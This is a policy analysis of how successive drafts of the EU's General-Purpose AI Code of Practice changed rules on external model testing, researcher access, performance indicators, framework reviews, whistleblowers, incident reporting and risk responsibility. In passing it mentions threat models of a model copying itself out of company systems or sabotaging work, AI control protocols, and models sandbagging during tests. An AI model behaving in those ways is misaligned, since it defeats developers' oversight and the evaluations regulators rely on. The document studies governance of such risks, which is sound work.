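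The chairs' second draft gave their own profession a role in the Code. It defined a state-of-the-art model test as one that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best. The same majority would decide whether two models were similar enough for a company to do less testing. By March the standard had become "relevant industry consensus" or guidance from the AI Office. The July version defined it, without referring to any group, as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice".

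That sequence doesn't fit the claim that safety researchers got whatever they wanted because they drafted the text. In their note on the March change, the chairs said only that the definition now took account of industry consensus and the AI Office's guidance. A lawyer might have pointed out that nobody can say who counts as an AI safety researcher, and a company would have had obvious reasons to prefer its industry's view.

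### What safety organisations got

Several organisations that work on AI safety or governance had an interest in these provisions, including The Future Society, SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute, Pour Demain, GovAI and the Partnership on AI. In their notes on the four provisions, the chairs name none of them and credit only "respondents" or "stakeholder feedback", if anyone.

Even a close match between one of these organisations' submissions and the next draft would not prove that the submission led to the change, because the organisations and the chairs read the same papers and company policies. One of the drafters was also GovAI's policy director, so an idea from GovAI could have entered the text without anyone filling in a survey.

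Some changes did go in the direction such groups would have favoured. In March the chairs extended protection against insider threats to cover the models themselves, so companies would have to guard against a model copying itself out of their systems or sabotaging their work. In their note, the chairs attribute two neighbouring changes to feedback, but say this one was made "to account for rogue internal deployment threat models". That suggests the idea was their own, though they may not have mentioned who raised it. The March draft also gives "AI control protocols" as an example of a mitigation. AI control is a line of research, begun at the non-profit Redwood Research, on keeping a model safe even if it is working against its developers.

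The second draft added non-human welfare to the looser list of risks, and the final one added concentration of power. These additions are harder to explain, because neither is in Recital 110 and the notes give no reason for them. Both topics are familiar to people who think about the long-term effects of AI, including some safety researchers. That suggests a possible source, but the evidence is weak.

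The texts show more clearly which requests failed, because a request to keep a provision can be checked against whether the provision survived. Anyone who wanted automated AI research restored as a separate risk, forecasts for every tier, or a common way for companies to measure danger did not get it. The second draft asked companies, where possible, to define tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The chairs deleted this in March because it contradicted the freedom they were giving companies to define tiers differently. They could have resolved this contradiction by reducing that freedom instead. One company's "critical" may now be another's "moderate", and a regulator will have trouble comparing them.

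Outside testing, on which safety groups also pressed the chairs, followed a course of its own.

### Would other chairs have written the same Code?

One could argue that the choice of chairs made little difference. Under Article 56(1) of the Act, the drafters had to take international approaches into account, and by late 2024 those included the G7's code for AI developers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments. On this view, any competent group would have read them, noticed that the leading companies already had safety policies, and written a code with risk tiers and stopping conditions.

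This argument is right about the basic structure, and about loss of control, at least as an entry on the list. It is weaker on the details. The law didn't require timelines, and one company's statement that it would make forecasts didn't oblige the drafters to demand them from everyone. The drafters could also have limited their treatment of AI research to the recital's brief mention of models training other models.

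The chairs might instead have come from product safety. CSIS describes the Act as product-safety legislation that relies heavily on harmonised standards, the technical rules that European standards bodies write. Experts in those rules would probably have begun with general risk-management standards, under which a company identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks. The actual chairs moved towards those standards in December, when they said alignment with them was their "primary goal" for the risk-assessment section. But a standards engineer would have been unlikely to think of asking whether a model underperforms on purpose during testing, which safety researchers call sandbagging. A provision asking companies to guard against this appears in the second draft and remains in the final text.

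The rival account, that safety researchers mattered mainly as authors, is better supported for the detailed testing requirements than for the list of main risks. There is strong evidence that the chairs' expertise shaped how companies must test models and what they must look for, but only weak evidence that their presence put loss of control on the list. The account also leaves out the influence researchers had before drafting started, through the company policies and international reports on which the chairs drew. Comparing drafts cannot measure that influence.

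### Where the chairs' discretion ended

Some of what the chairs proposed in November was gone by July, and the pattern suggests that legal limits were the reason. The first draft committed companies to do "significant amounts of exploratory work" on unknown risks and to try to share their best safety tests with others, which would have benefited the whole field. One of its drafting principles was headed "Support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem". In December, the chairs rewrote that heading using the Act's phrase "human centric and trustworthy AI".

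The March draft added a condition to both duties, which now applied only "when necessary to effectively assess or mitigate systemic risk" of the company's own models. This wording closely follows Article 55. The chairs also argued that models can affect one another's risks, and their note calls this "the basis" for the duty to share methods. This suggests that someone had asked them for a legal basis. The final text still requires companies to include open-ended testing when they evaluate a model, but it moves the sharing of methods to a recital, where Signatories merely recognise its advantages.

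The AI Office's lawyers are the most likely source of that condition, because the Office was advising the chairs and would have to enforce the code. The evidence for this is moderate, since it rests on the wording and the chairs never said so. Companies also had reasons to want the condition, because sharing costs money and helps competitors.

On other matters the chairs could only make recommendations. In an appendix to the third draft, they asked the AI Office to have the Code reviewed every two years, with a faster procedure for emergencies that threatened large-scale irreversible harm. The AI Office and the AI Board, which had to approve the text, did not have to agree. In their July statement the safety chairs asked again for an updating mechanism, "as we recommended previously". In nine months of working with the AI Office, they had also found that following developments at the frontier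 of AI was "nobody's job", and they asked for a unit to do it.

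## How did the duty to have outsiders test models change?

Every version of the Code required providers of models with systemic risk to let independent outsiders test those models. The duty was broadest in November 2024. The chairs narrowed it in December, widened it in March 2025 and narrowed it again in July. They never made it voluntary, although Google and Microsoft asked them to.

### Before release

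Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, would have required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The rule covered every model with systemic risk, with no exemption for models similar to their predecessors or for companies that couldn't find a tester. But companies could have disputed what "sufficient" meant.

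Measure 16.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was longer and narrower. A company needed outside assessors only for those systemic risks that met at least one of two conditions:

- the company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market
- the company lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work required sensitive national security information

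A company that searched in good faith but found no qualified outside assessor could rely on its own tests and explain this in its Model Report. The duty therefore applied in fewer cases, but it came with more requirements. Assessors had to know the field, keep information secure and have safeguards against conflicts of interest. Companies had to give them enough access, time and resources, and let them report their results independently.

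In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs reversed the default by requiring outsiders to assess every systemic risk the company had identified, unless the whole model was exempt. A model could be exempt if it was "safely derived" from an earlier model or at least as safe as another model with systemic risk.

To count as similarly safe, a new model had to score no higher than the model it was compared with on any relevant benchmark, and it could have no additional capabilities. Few new models would have passed, since companies usually release a model because it is better than their last one. A company would also have struggled to compare its model with a rival's closed model, because it needed to know about that model's design and safeguards.

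The requirements for a company without an outside assessor also became stricter. The December draft only required the company to justify not having one, while the March draft required it to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, and therefore whether it could release the model.

Some of the March changes favoured companies. The duty would start only on 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's rules for these models began to apply. A company could reject an assessor who wouldn't agree to protect commercial secrets, even if nobody else was available. Lack of in-house expertise no longer triggered an outside assessment if the model was similar to an existing one. On balance the duty still grew, because a single new danger now triggered outside assessment of all a model's systemic risks.

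The chairs' notes on the March draft don't mention this growth. They describe the later start, the confidentiality rule and other answers to stakeholders' worries. Anyone who read only the notes would think the chairs had weakened the duty.

The July rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to that risk, and the other is for a company that has searched early and properly and still failed to appoint anyone. Compared with March, the duty shrank in three ways:

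- The exemption works risk by risk again, as it had in December, so a new danger in biology no longer brings in outsiders to test for hacking.
- Outsiders only have to run model evaluations, which are tests of the model itself. The March draft required them to carry out risk assessments, which could also have included judging how likely and how severe the harm would be.
- A company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

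The rule also became stricter in places. The November start date and the separate exemption for safely derived models are gone, though many of those models would presumably count as similarly safe. The example of a proper search is now a public call open for 20 business days, up from two weeks. Companies must repeat the full risk assessment after release in certain circumstances, and that assessment includes the Appendix 3 evaluations, so outsiders may have to test the same model more than once.

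The December list of qualifications for testers included protection against conflicts of interest. The March and July lists omit it, although both texts still call the testers independent. Lobbying is unlikely to be the reason, since a group of providers had itself asked for assessors of "genuine impartiality".

### How a model counts as "similarly safe"

The exemption depends on comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". According to Samwald and colleagues, a reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

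The company then has to show that three things are true of the new model:

- it opens up no materially different way for the harm to happen
- it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains
- nothing else known about it would materially increase the risk

The company must justify all this in its Model Report and leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know. If the reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

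This exemption has two weak points. First, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. Second, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a company releases a slightly better model and skips outside testing because the gain is minor, but completes the rest of the assessment. That model can then be the reference for the next one, which is slightly better again. Each increase must be immaterial, but Appendix 2 doesn't limit the number of increases, so after five the company could have a noticeably more dangerous model that no outsider has tested. The AI Office could object that the increase had become material if it compared the latest model with the first, and not just with its immediate predecessor.

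### Two models under four rules

Suppose a company plans to release two models in 2026. The first, a breakthrough model, can guide an amateur through a step in making a pathogen that no model on the market can explain, but it is no better at hacking than the company's previous model. The second, an update to that previous model, scores slightly higher on most tests but has no new dangerous capabilities.

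| Text | Breakthrough model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Outside testing | Outside testing, though less might be "sufficient" |
| Second draft | Outside assessment of the biological risk; none for hacking if the company has its own experts | None if the company has its own experts |
| Third draft | Outside assessment of every identified risk, including hacking | Outside assessment of every identified risk, unless the update counts as safely derived |
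| Final text | Outside evaluation for the biological risk only | None, if the higher scores don't materially increase any risk |

All four rules cover the breakthrough model, but they differ much more on the update. Under the March draft, a few extra points on a benchmark could have meant that the update needed as much outside testing as the breakthrough model. Avoiding such a poor use of scarce testers is a good reason for the July wording, whether or not any company asked for it.

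Only the December text based the need for outside testing partly on what the company itself could assess. If testing the update for biological risks had required secret information held by a government, the company would have needed outside help even though the model was nothing new. The final text mentions tests that stand in for classified material only as one example of a method.

Sub-Measure 17.1 did not cover the case where nobody qualified is willing to test the breakthrough model. Under the December rule, the company could have released the model with an explanation. Under the March and July rules, it has to treat the missing test as a reason for doubt, which should tip the decision against release if its own results are borderline. However, the company decides how much weight to give that doubt.

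### After release

Outside researchers often find problems only once a model is public, and they risk having the company close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Measure 16.2 of the second draft required providers of closed models to offer this protection.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
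|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Non-restrictive" access to the released model | Access through an API, with free credits, to the released model and to versions without some safeguards | Free access to the most capable released version and to the one with the fewest safeguards |
| Longest wait for access | 30 days, as an indicator | None given | None given |
| Longest wait before publishing | 60 days, as an indicator | 30 days, with an exception for serious risk | 30 business days, with a similar exception |
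| Protection from retaliation | For assessors acting in good faith and within the rules | For assessors who meet four conditions | For evaluators who meet five conditions |
| Exempt models | Openly released models have other ways to comply | Fully open-source models comply automatically | Similarly safe or safer models |

An API is an interface through which other software can send requests to a model without seeing its inner workings.

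The 30 days in this table refer to two different periods. In the December draft, they were the time within which a researcher should get access after a formal request. That target was only a suggested performance indicator, and the March draft dropped it along with the others, so a company that takes half a year to answer an application breaks no stated deadline. The 30 days in the March draft limit how long a company can make a researcher wait before publishing. The July text changed these to business days, which makes the limit about six weeks.

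Outsiders got deeper access to models even as the chairs dropped the deadline. The March draft added access to versions of the model without certain safeguards, so that researchers can see what a model can do if someone removes them. The final text added access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Measure 3.5 of the final text drops the words "safe harbour" but keeps the ban on legal and technical retaliation.

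That ban may protect fewer people than the December version. It covers "the independent external evaluators", which in context seems to mean those the company has selected under its published criteria. It does not clearly cover a student who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary paid account. Under the new exemption, a company that considers its model similarly safe with regard to a risk also need not give researchers this special access to study that risk, even though they are the people most likely to discover that the company was wrong.

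The March draft barred companies from storing and analysing what researchers typed and received without the researchers' permission. For research after release, the July text lets companies use the results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but not to train models without permission. This loosening is sensible because companies need to examine flaws to fix them.

### Who asked for what

The chairs explained the December rule on testing before release more fully than almost any other change. They wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements and others wanted the whole Commitment to be voluntary. Providers worried that there were too few assessors, that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders, whom the chairs did not name, insisted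 on mandatory testing before deployment.

The two conditions were a compromise that favoured the providers, because the first draft had already made outside testing mandatory. There is strong evidence that the providers' objections helped to narrow the duty. Another explanation is the law itself, since the chairs said the new rule matched their reading of Recital 114 of the Act, which mentions internal and external testing "as appropriate". Applying that phrase requires deciding when outside testing is appropriate, and the conditions specified this.

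Several companies' requests are public because organisations that lobby the German parliament and government must disclose their papers in a register. The most detailed is the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is marked "confidential" on every page and was written on behalf of several unnamed providers. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) shows that Google's German subsidiary filed it and sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft came out. The paper urges the chairs and the AI Office to adopt its recommendations, so they probably received it too, though the register lists only the ministry.

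Google also sent members of the Bundestag a one-page summary, *AI Act Code of Practice*, on 17 February. In it, Google complained of mandatory risk assessments by outsiders at every step of AI development. The December draft contained no such blanket duty.

Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry two papers, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). It sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* on 10 February and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April, in each case after the chairs had stopped taking written comments on that draft.

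The companies lost on the main point, which was whether outside assessment before release would be optional. In their joint paper, the providers proposed that it be optional, and encouraged only when both of the December conditions were met. Two weeks later the chairs published a draft that made it the default. In April Microsoft again asked for a voluntary measure, adding a third condition that the company could find a qualified assessor, but the final text did not make the assessment voluntary.

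Google and Microsoft got more of what they wanted on the terms of access. The joint paper and Microsoft's February paper both objected to the phrase "non-restrictive" access, and the joint paper called for limiting outsiders to an API. The chairs' note in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that stakeholders were concerned about that phrase and confirms that API access is enough after release. There is strong evidence that objections caused this change, but only moderate evidence that Google's and Microsoft's did, because the chairs named nobody. Few respondents had objected to the first draft's version, so the chairs seem to have caused the dispute by adding detail.

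The rule on trade secrets has a similar history. The joint paper asked that assessors respect trade secrets, and the chairs added this in March, crediting "some stakeholders". It also argued that assessors should not be able to publish their results. The March rule on testing before release no longer guaranteed that assessors could report independently, which fits that request, but the rule on testing after release protected publication. The chairs didn't explain the difference, so the dropped guarantee is weak evidence of the joint paper's influence.

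The joint paper also proposed requiring an outside assessment only if a model's additional risk passed a threshold of materiality, such as "substantial". The March draft had no such threshold, but the July text uses "material" or "materially" throughout the exemption. The evidence that the proposal caused this change is weak, because "material" is a common legal term and a test that most updates would fail was going to need fixing anyway.

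The joint paper called two measures "a red line": non-restrictive access, which the chairs dropped, and "white-box" and "grey-box" access, which lets assessors see all or part of a model's inner workings. The final text no longer uses those terms but still requires, where appropriate, access to a model's internal activations (numbers that show how it processes an input) and gradients (numbers that show how it would change in training). Google signed the whole Code despite this requirement.

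(The joint paper also fills a gap in the history of the discrimination rule. It asked for large-scale discrimination to leave the mandatory list, and attributed the suggestion to open questions in the chairs' own feedback form. That makes it likelier that the request reached the drafters, and also that they were already considering the change.)

There is much less to compare on the other side. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has an entry in the same register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025). In its single sentence, the institute asks for the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties. The institute opened the entry in June 2024, before the drafting began, but may have added the sentence later, since it appears in a version from June 2025. Both the first draft and the final text broadly meet the request.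 The chairs recorded strong calls for mandatory testing, so safety groups may have helped to keep the duty or to widen it in March, but nothing links either outcome to a particular group.

The chairs kept the duty even though its legal basis was open to challenge. A critic writing for Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, argued that the Act requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but not independent outside assessment. Microsoft likewise said that Recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing. This objection is strong because a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The chairs could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, and that a company's own word is not an adequate assessment of a new kind of danger. Making the measure voluntary would have pleased the companies and avoided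 the legal argument, so the chairs' decision to keep it mandatory suggests that they cared about outside testing for its own sake.

### Were there too few testers?

The argument that assessors were in short supply had some merit in early 2025. Microsoft wrote that "expert external assessors of model-level systemic risks are few" and that the science of testing was young. The chairs accepted enough of this to offer the grace period until November 2025, which implies they expected the market to grow. Brundage, who judged the second draft as a whole, thought big companies could mostly meet even its most demanding requirements. Küsters complained in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the role of external evaluations was still unclear.

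By late 2026, the largest companies could find outsiders and give them far more access than an API provides. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies can redact some information, but the assessors publish their own findings.

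These arrangements are hard to reconcile with the claim that deep access is too dangerous to give. They also show that companies that want outside testers can get them. However, neither arrangement is evidence that the Code or any other European rule prompted it.

Microsoft still has a point about the number of evaluators. METR is on both lists, so the two companies share one of their main assessors, and four organisations would struggle to serve every provider of a model with systemic risk if all of them needed evaluators in the same month. Appendix 3.5 also requires an evaluator to have significant expertise in the particular risk, so a team that is good at testing for loss of control does not automatically qualify to test for biological weapons.

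The shortage is therefore a better argument for the fallback than for a voluntary rule. A company that can't find a tester is already excused, provided it has looked properly and takes the missing evidence into account. The fallback will matter most to smaller developers, who can't offer an assessor the money or prestige that Anthropic and OpenAI can. Appendix 3.5 lets them ask the AI Office for help, which the Office "may" provide.

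## What happened to performance indicators, periodic reviews and whistleblower protection?

In March 2025 the chairs dropped many performance indicators, including the 30-day target for giving outside researchers access to a model. Between December and July they also reduced how often companies must review their Safety and Security Frameworks, and twice cut the rules on whistleblowing. The final text keeps a yearly review of whether a Framework is good enough (an adequacy assessment), and it still mentions whistleblowers, though no longer in a Commitment of their own. Torchio and Goodger nevertheless list both adequacy assessments and whistleblower protection among the things removed from the final text.

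### The indicators

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 23 performance indicators for its governance Commitments (14 to 21). One was that a large company had appointed a Chief Risk Officer, or equivalent, with enough staff. Another was that a company ran training or campaigns about whistleblowing at least once a year. Others had no number or deadline, such as that a company's Framework was comparable "in rigor, breadth, and depth" to those of similar providers.

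It was hard to tell how binding the indicators were. The chairs called them preliminary and labelled those for models with systemic risk "potential", but didn't use that word in the copyright section. In their drafting plan, they suggested attaching several indicators to a Measure on a severe risk, "thereby requiring providers" to reduce the risk or show that it was extremely unlikely. They also expected the final Code's indicators to be more detailed than the draft's.

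Less than three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* told readers to expect no performance indicators, without explaining the reversal there. The closest it comes to a reason is in a note on who in a company is responsible for risk. Some stakeholders had found that Commitment too prescriptive, partly because they took its indicators to be compulsory. That was a natural reading given the drafting plan, but the note says it "was not our intention in drafting".

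Providers had complained about particular indicators, but the papers they sent to German ministries did not ask for all indicators to be removed. Their joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* called for deleting KPI 15.4, under which an outside auditor would approve a company's review of its Framework, and KPI 15.5, the comparison with other providers' Frameworks. It also objected to indicators on copyright, repeated testing and the sharing of safety tools. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* asked only for the indicators to be "as streamlined and outcome oriented as possible".

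The chairs wrote in December that they had added indicators on responsibility because other stakeholders had suggested "robust oversight measures", such as internal audit, but did not name them. In its next survey (copy posted by COMMUNIA, 2025), the AI Office invited comments on the indicators as well as the Commitments and Measures, but the answers are not public.

There is moderate evidence that providers' complaints contributed to the removal of the performance indicators. The chairs were also trying to simplify the whole text, and dropping one of its three levels was an obvious way to do it. The law is an unlikely explanation, because Article 56 of the Act provides for indicators in codes "as appropriate", which left the chairs free to keep them.

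If the indicators were never compulsory, dropping them did not cancel any duty. Some only repeated the Commitment above them. KPI 15.1, for example, was that companies review their Frameworks every six months, which Commitment 15 already required. A stricter rule replaced KPI 15.5. Companies must now keep their Frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" instead of comparable to others. But the final rules on Framework reviews contain nothing like KPI 15.4.

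The chairs sharpened the reporting Commitments instead, though these are only a partial substitute. The AI Office can learn from a report what a company did, but it must decide for itself how much would have been enough.

Maiziere (2025), in *EU's AI Code of Practice*, a summary for the British trade association techUK, identified the removal of the performance indicators as a major difference from the second draft. Even without the indicators, twelve European digital associations found the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

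### How often must a company review its Framework?

In the second draft, the chairs changed the reviews from yearly to six-monthly. They also spelled out two separate checks, the adequacy assessment and an adherence assessment of whether the company had followed its Framework.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular adequacy review | Every six months | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
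| Earlier review after material changes | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Check that the company followed its Framework | Six months after releasing a model | Only when it updates a Model Report | Part of the yearly review |
| Assessment when a new model is on the way | Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office | The same, with detailed plans for that model | None |
| What the AI Office receives | The adequacy assessment | The adequacy assessment | The Framework and its updates |

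The providers most wanted to delete Commitment 15. They argued that the Model Report already documented whether a company was following its Framework, and that the assessments resembled compliance audits. If the commitment stayed, they wanted a yearly review. Microsoft wanted companies to report only when a model's risk profile had changed significantly.

The March draft combined the last two requests by requiring companies to review the Framework once a year or after a material change, whichever came first. In their note in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had complained of too much paperwork for too little benefit, and that the complaints were strongest about the adherence assessment and the frequency. This is strong evidence that providers' objections caused the change.

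The third draft reduced the review requirement and did not just remove duplicates. Suppose a company releases a model in March and skips one of the tests that its Framework prescribes. The second draft would have required it to look for such lapses by September. The third required a check only when the company updated the Model Report, which it had to do only if something had materially changed, so an unnoticed lapse might never have been found.

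The adherence check came back in July. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires companies to assess both adequacy and adherence at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. The company in the example would have to record that it skipped the test and why, and plan a remedy if the lapse could recur. This is more specific than the second draft, which called for a check on whether the model had adhered to the Framework but did not require reasons. The chairs published no explanation for the change, which went against what the providers had asked for.

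So Torchio and Goodger are wrong about adequacy assessments in general, but one kind did disappear. In the third draft, the chairs had added an assessment specific to each new model, due four weeks after the company notified the AI Office that the model would meet the threshold for systemic risk. It would have covered the company's forecasts, its plans for testing and safeguards, and any serious dangers during development, such as AI that made the company's own researchers five times as productive. In some cases the company would have had to update the assessment while still developing the model.

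In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft objected that four weeks was too early because companies would usually not have finished training the model, so the assessment would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture". It proposed deleting the measure and moving the useful parts to the rules on Frameworks and Model Reports. The final text roughly follows this proposal. Companies must have their Framework ready within the same four weeks and describe in the Model Report how they intend to develop the model further over the next six months.

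There is moderate evidence that objections like Microsoft's caused this change. The request was specific and the text changed to match it, but the chairs had already written in March that they expected to streamline these assessments further.

Microsoft's point about timing is fair for judging the finished model but weaker for warning the regulator, because a warning has to come before the work is complete. The AI Office has lost a scheduled account of what a company is building and what could go wrong on the way. Torchio and Goodger have good reason to worry about this, but they go too far in writing that the final Code has no safeguards during development. Measure 1.2 requires companies to keep assessing a model throughout its life, including with lighter tests at points they set in advance.

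A six-month interval also returned for Model Reports. Some stakeholders had read the second draft as requiring a new report every six months, and in March the chairs clarified that only a material change would require one. Under Measure 7.6 of the final text, a provider must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Providers had argued against fixed intervals throughout, so their lobbying can't explain this addition. Nothing public shows who asked for it.

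### Whistleblowers

The EU's whistleblowing directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to infringements of the Act, and a voluntary code cannot remove that protection.

In the second draft, companies with more than 50 employees committed to following the directive. As stakeholders had asked, the chairs also listed the directive's main requirements, including confidential reporting channels, an acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months and protection from retaliation. They encouraged smaller companies to offer similar protection.

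In March the chairs moved this list into a possible recital. They wrote that some stakeholders feared legal ambiguity if the Code's summary diverged from the directive, while several small companies and civil society organisations wanted the Code to mention the directive. The move addressed both concerns, which is strong evidence that feedback caused it. For companies already bound by the directive, the change removed only a repetition of its rules. The indicators had gone slightly beyond the directive by including anonymous reporting channels, which it leaves to each Member State.

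The chairs replaced the list with a short requirement of their own. Companies would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, and would tell workers once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one existed. The chairs called this requirement "modest", but it went beyond Article 87, which covers reports of infringements. A worker may know about a dangerous capability even though the employer has broken no rule.

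The new duty also applied to companies of every size. Stakeholders had worried that the directive leaves out providers with fewer than 50 employees. They were partly mistaken, because that threshold applies to the duty to set up internal reporting channels, not to the protection from retaliation.

The final text, published in July, dropped the separate Commitment. Companies instead promise in Measure 8.3 to promote a "healthy risk culture", and not retaliating is the last of seven examples of such a culture. The example is worded more broadly than the March duty. It protects any person who learned the information through work for the company, which would include contractors, and it defines retaliation to include legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. Another example is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy.

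If an engineer told the AI Office that a model was better at planning cyberattacks than her employer's tests suggested, and the company demoted her for it, the company would have broken a commitment under the March draft. Under the final text, the demotion would be evidence of a poor risk culture, and the company could answer that it meets the other six examples of a healthy one. If she had also reported that the company was ignoring its duties under the Act, the directive would protect her whatever the Code says. But that protection depends on Article 87, which under the Act's original timetable applied only from 2 August 2026, so the weaker wording mattered most in the Code's first year.

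The Commitment was therefore removed, but some whistleblower protection remains. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to reinstate the protections in its review of the Code, which they expect by 2027.

The evidence does not show who caused the July change. Microsoft's April paper, which reviews the third draft in detail, doesn't mention whistleblowers. The chairs may have had trouble with the legal basis, since they had derived the duty from the part of Article 55 on assessing and reducing risks, which doesn't mention workers. A lawyer could easily have argued that this read too much into the article, but there is no record of one doing so.

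### Serious incidents: a rule that most respondents wanted

The chairs reported in December that respondents were positive about incident reporting, and in March that there was "broad-based agreement" on its importance. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires such reports, so companies had little basis for arguing that incident reporting went beyond the Act. The disagreements were about details, and the rules became stricter on most of them.

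| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| How long companies keep records | At least 12 months | At least 36 months | At least five years |
| Near misses | Encouraged | Known ones that preceded a similar serious incident | One example of data to include in a report |

In the second draft, companies committed to concentrating on incidents that were "more feasible to identify". The examples covered deaths, damage to infrastructure and harm to property. They left out breaches of fundamental-rights law, which created a loophole because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes them. Several stakeholders objected to the passage. In March, the chairs deleted it and gave companies 15 days to report breaches of fundamental-rights law.

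The drafters adapted the reporting deadlines from Article 73 of the Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. In the final text, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The March draft had also set a ten-day limit for grave physical injuries, which now fall under the 15-day limit, but the final text makes clear that harm to health includes mental health.

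The chairs wrote that several stakeholders had found a 12-month retention period too short, which is strong evidence that stakeholder input led to the longer period in March. The chairs gave no reason for the further extension to five years.

Companies had less success here than elsewhere. In their joint paper, the providers asked to be required to investigate only when there was a "reasonable suspicion" that their model was involved. The final deadlines apply when a company suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood", but Article 73 uses much the same test, so the match is weak evidence of influence. The providers also asked to have to consider the AI Office's future reporting templates, but not follow them. The later texts drop the commitment to follow templates and instead list the required information directly, so the companies had little to gain from this request.

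Near misses were the exception to the general agreement. The second draft had made reporting them voluntary, but in March the chairs brought back a narrow duty to report them. A company reporting a serious incident had to include any similar earlier near misses it knew of. Microsoft asked for this to be made voluntary too, because the Act covers only actual incidents and the scope of "near miss" was unclear. In July the chairs kept near misses only as an example of the patterns a company should report if it finds them while monitoring its model and can reasonably connect them to the incident.

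There is moderate evidence that objections like Microsoft's caused this further cut. However, near misses gained a role elsewhere in the final text. If one suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company may have to reassess its Framework before the yearly review is due.

### Who is responsible for the risks?

The indicator about a Chief Risk Officer belonged to Commitment 14, on how a company divides responsibility for systemic risk. The chairs had based the Commitment's structure on the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which separates the managers whose work creates risks from the people who monitor those risks and from the auditors who check on both. In their joint paper, the providers called the Commitment "overly prescriptive and cumbersome" and argued that the Code should not dictate reporting lines or audit functions.

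The March draft stated the goal more generally and then described ways to meet it. The AI Office would presume that a company had divided responsibility properly if it followed the Three Lines Model or one of three other published standards and frameworks. The company could instead meet a list of conditions in the Code. The chairs attributed this approach to complaints about prescriptiveness and to a "common request" for references to existing standards. This is strong evidence that stakeholders influenced the draft, though the chairs did not say which group made the request.

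The final text keeps the list of conditions but drops the option of following a standard instead, which may have been easier. One of the conditions requires at least one senior executive to monitor systemic risk without also being in charge of research or product development. Previously, a company that had combined those jobs could have relied on a standard.

Some of the conditions became looser. In March, the internal audit team had to be organisationally independent of the executives and follow industry best practice. In July, a company could use an internal audit team "or equivalent", whose work only had to be "appropriate". This wording may suit a small company that has no audit department, but it also lets a large company dispute what is required.

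The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) is about what this Commitment, now number 8, means. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which covers dividing responsibilities, because that Measure most needs clarifying. Measure 8.1 is also by far the most detailed of the Commitment's three Measures, so the detail that survived from the earlier drafts did not settle what companies have to do. For instance, the Measure does not specify what counts as the equivalent of an internal audit team, or when a company's risks are serious enough to warrant outside auditors too.

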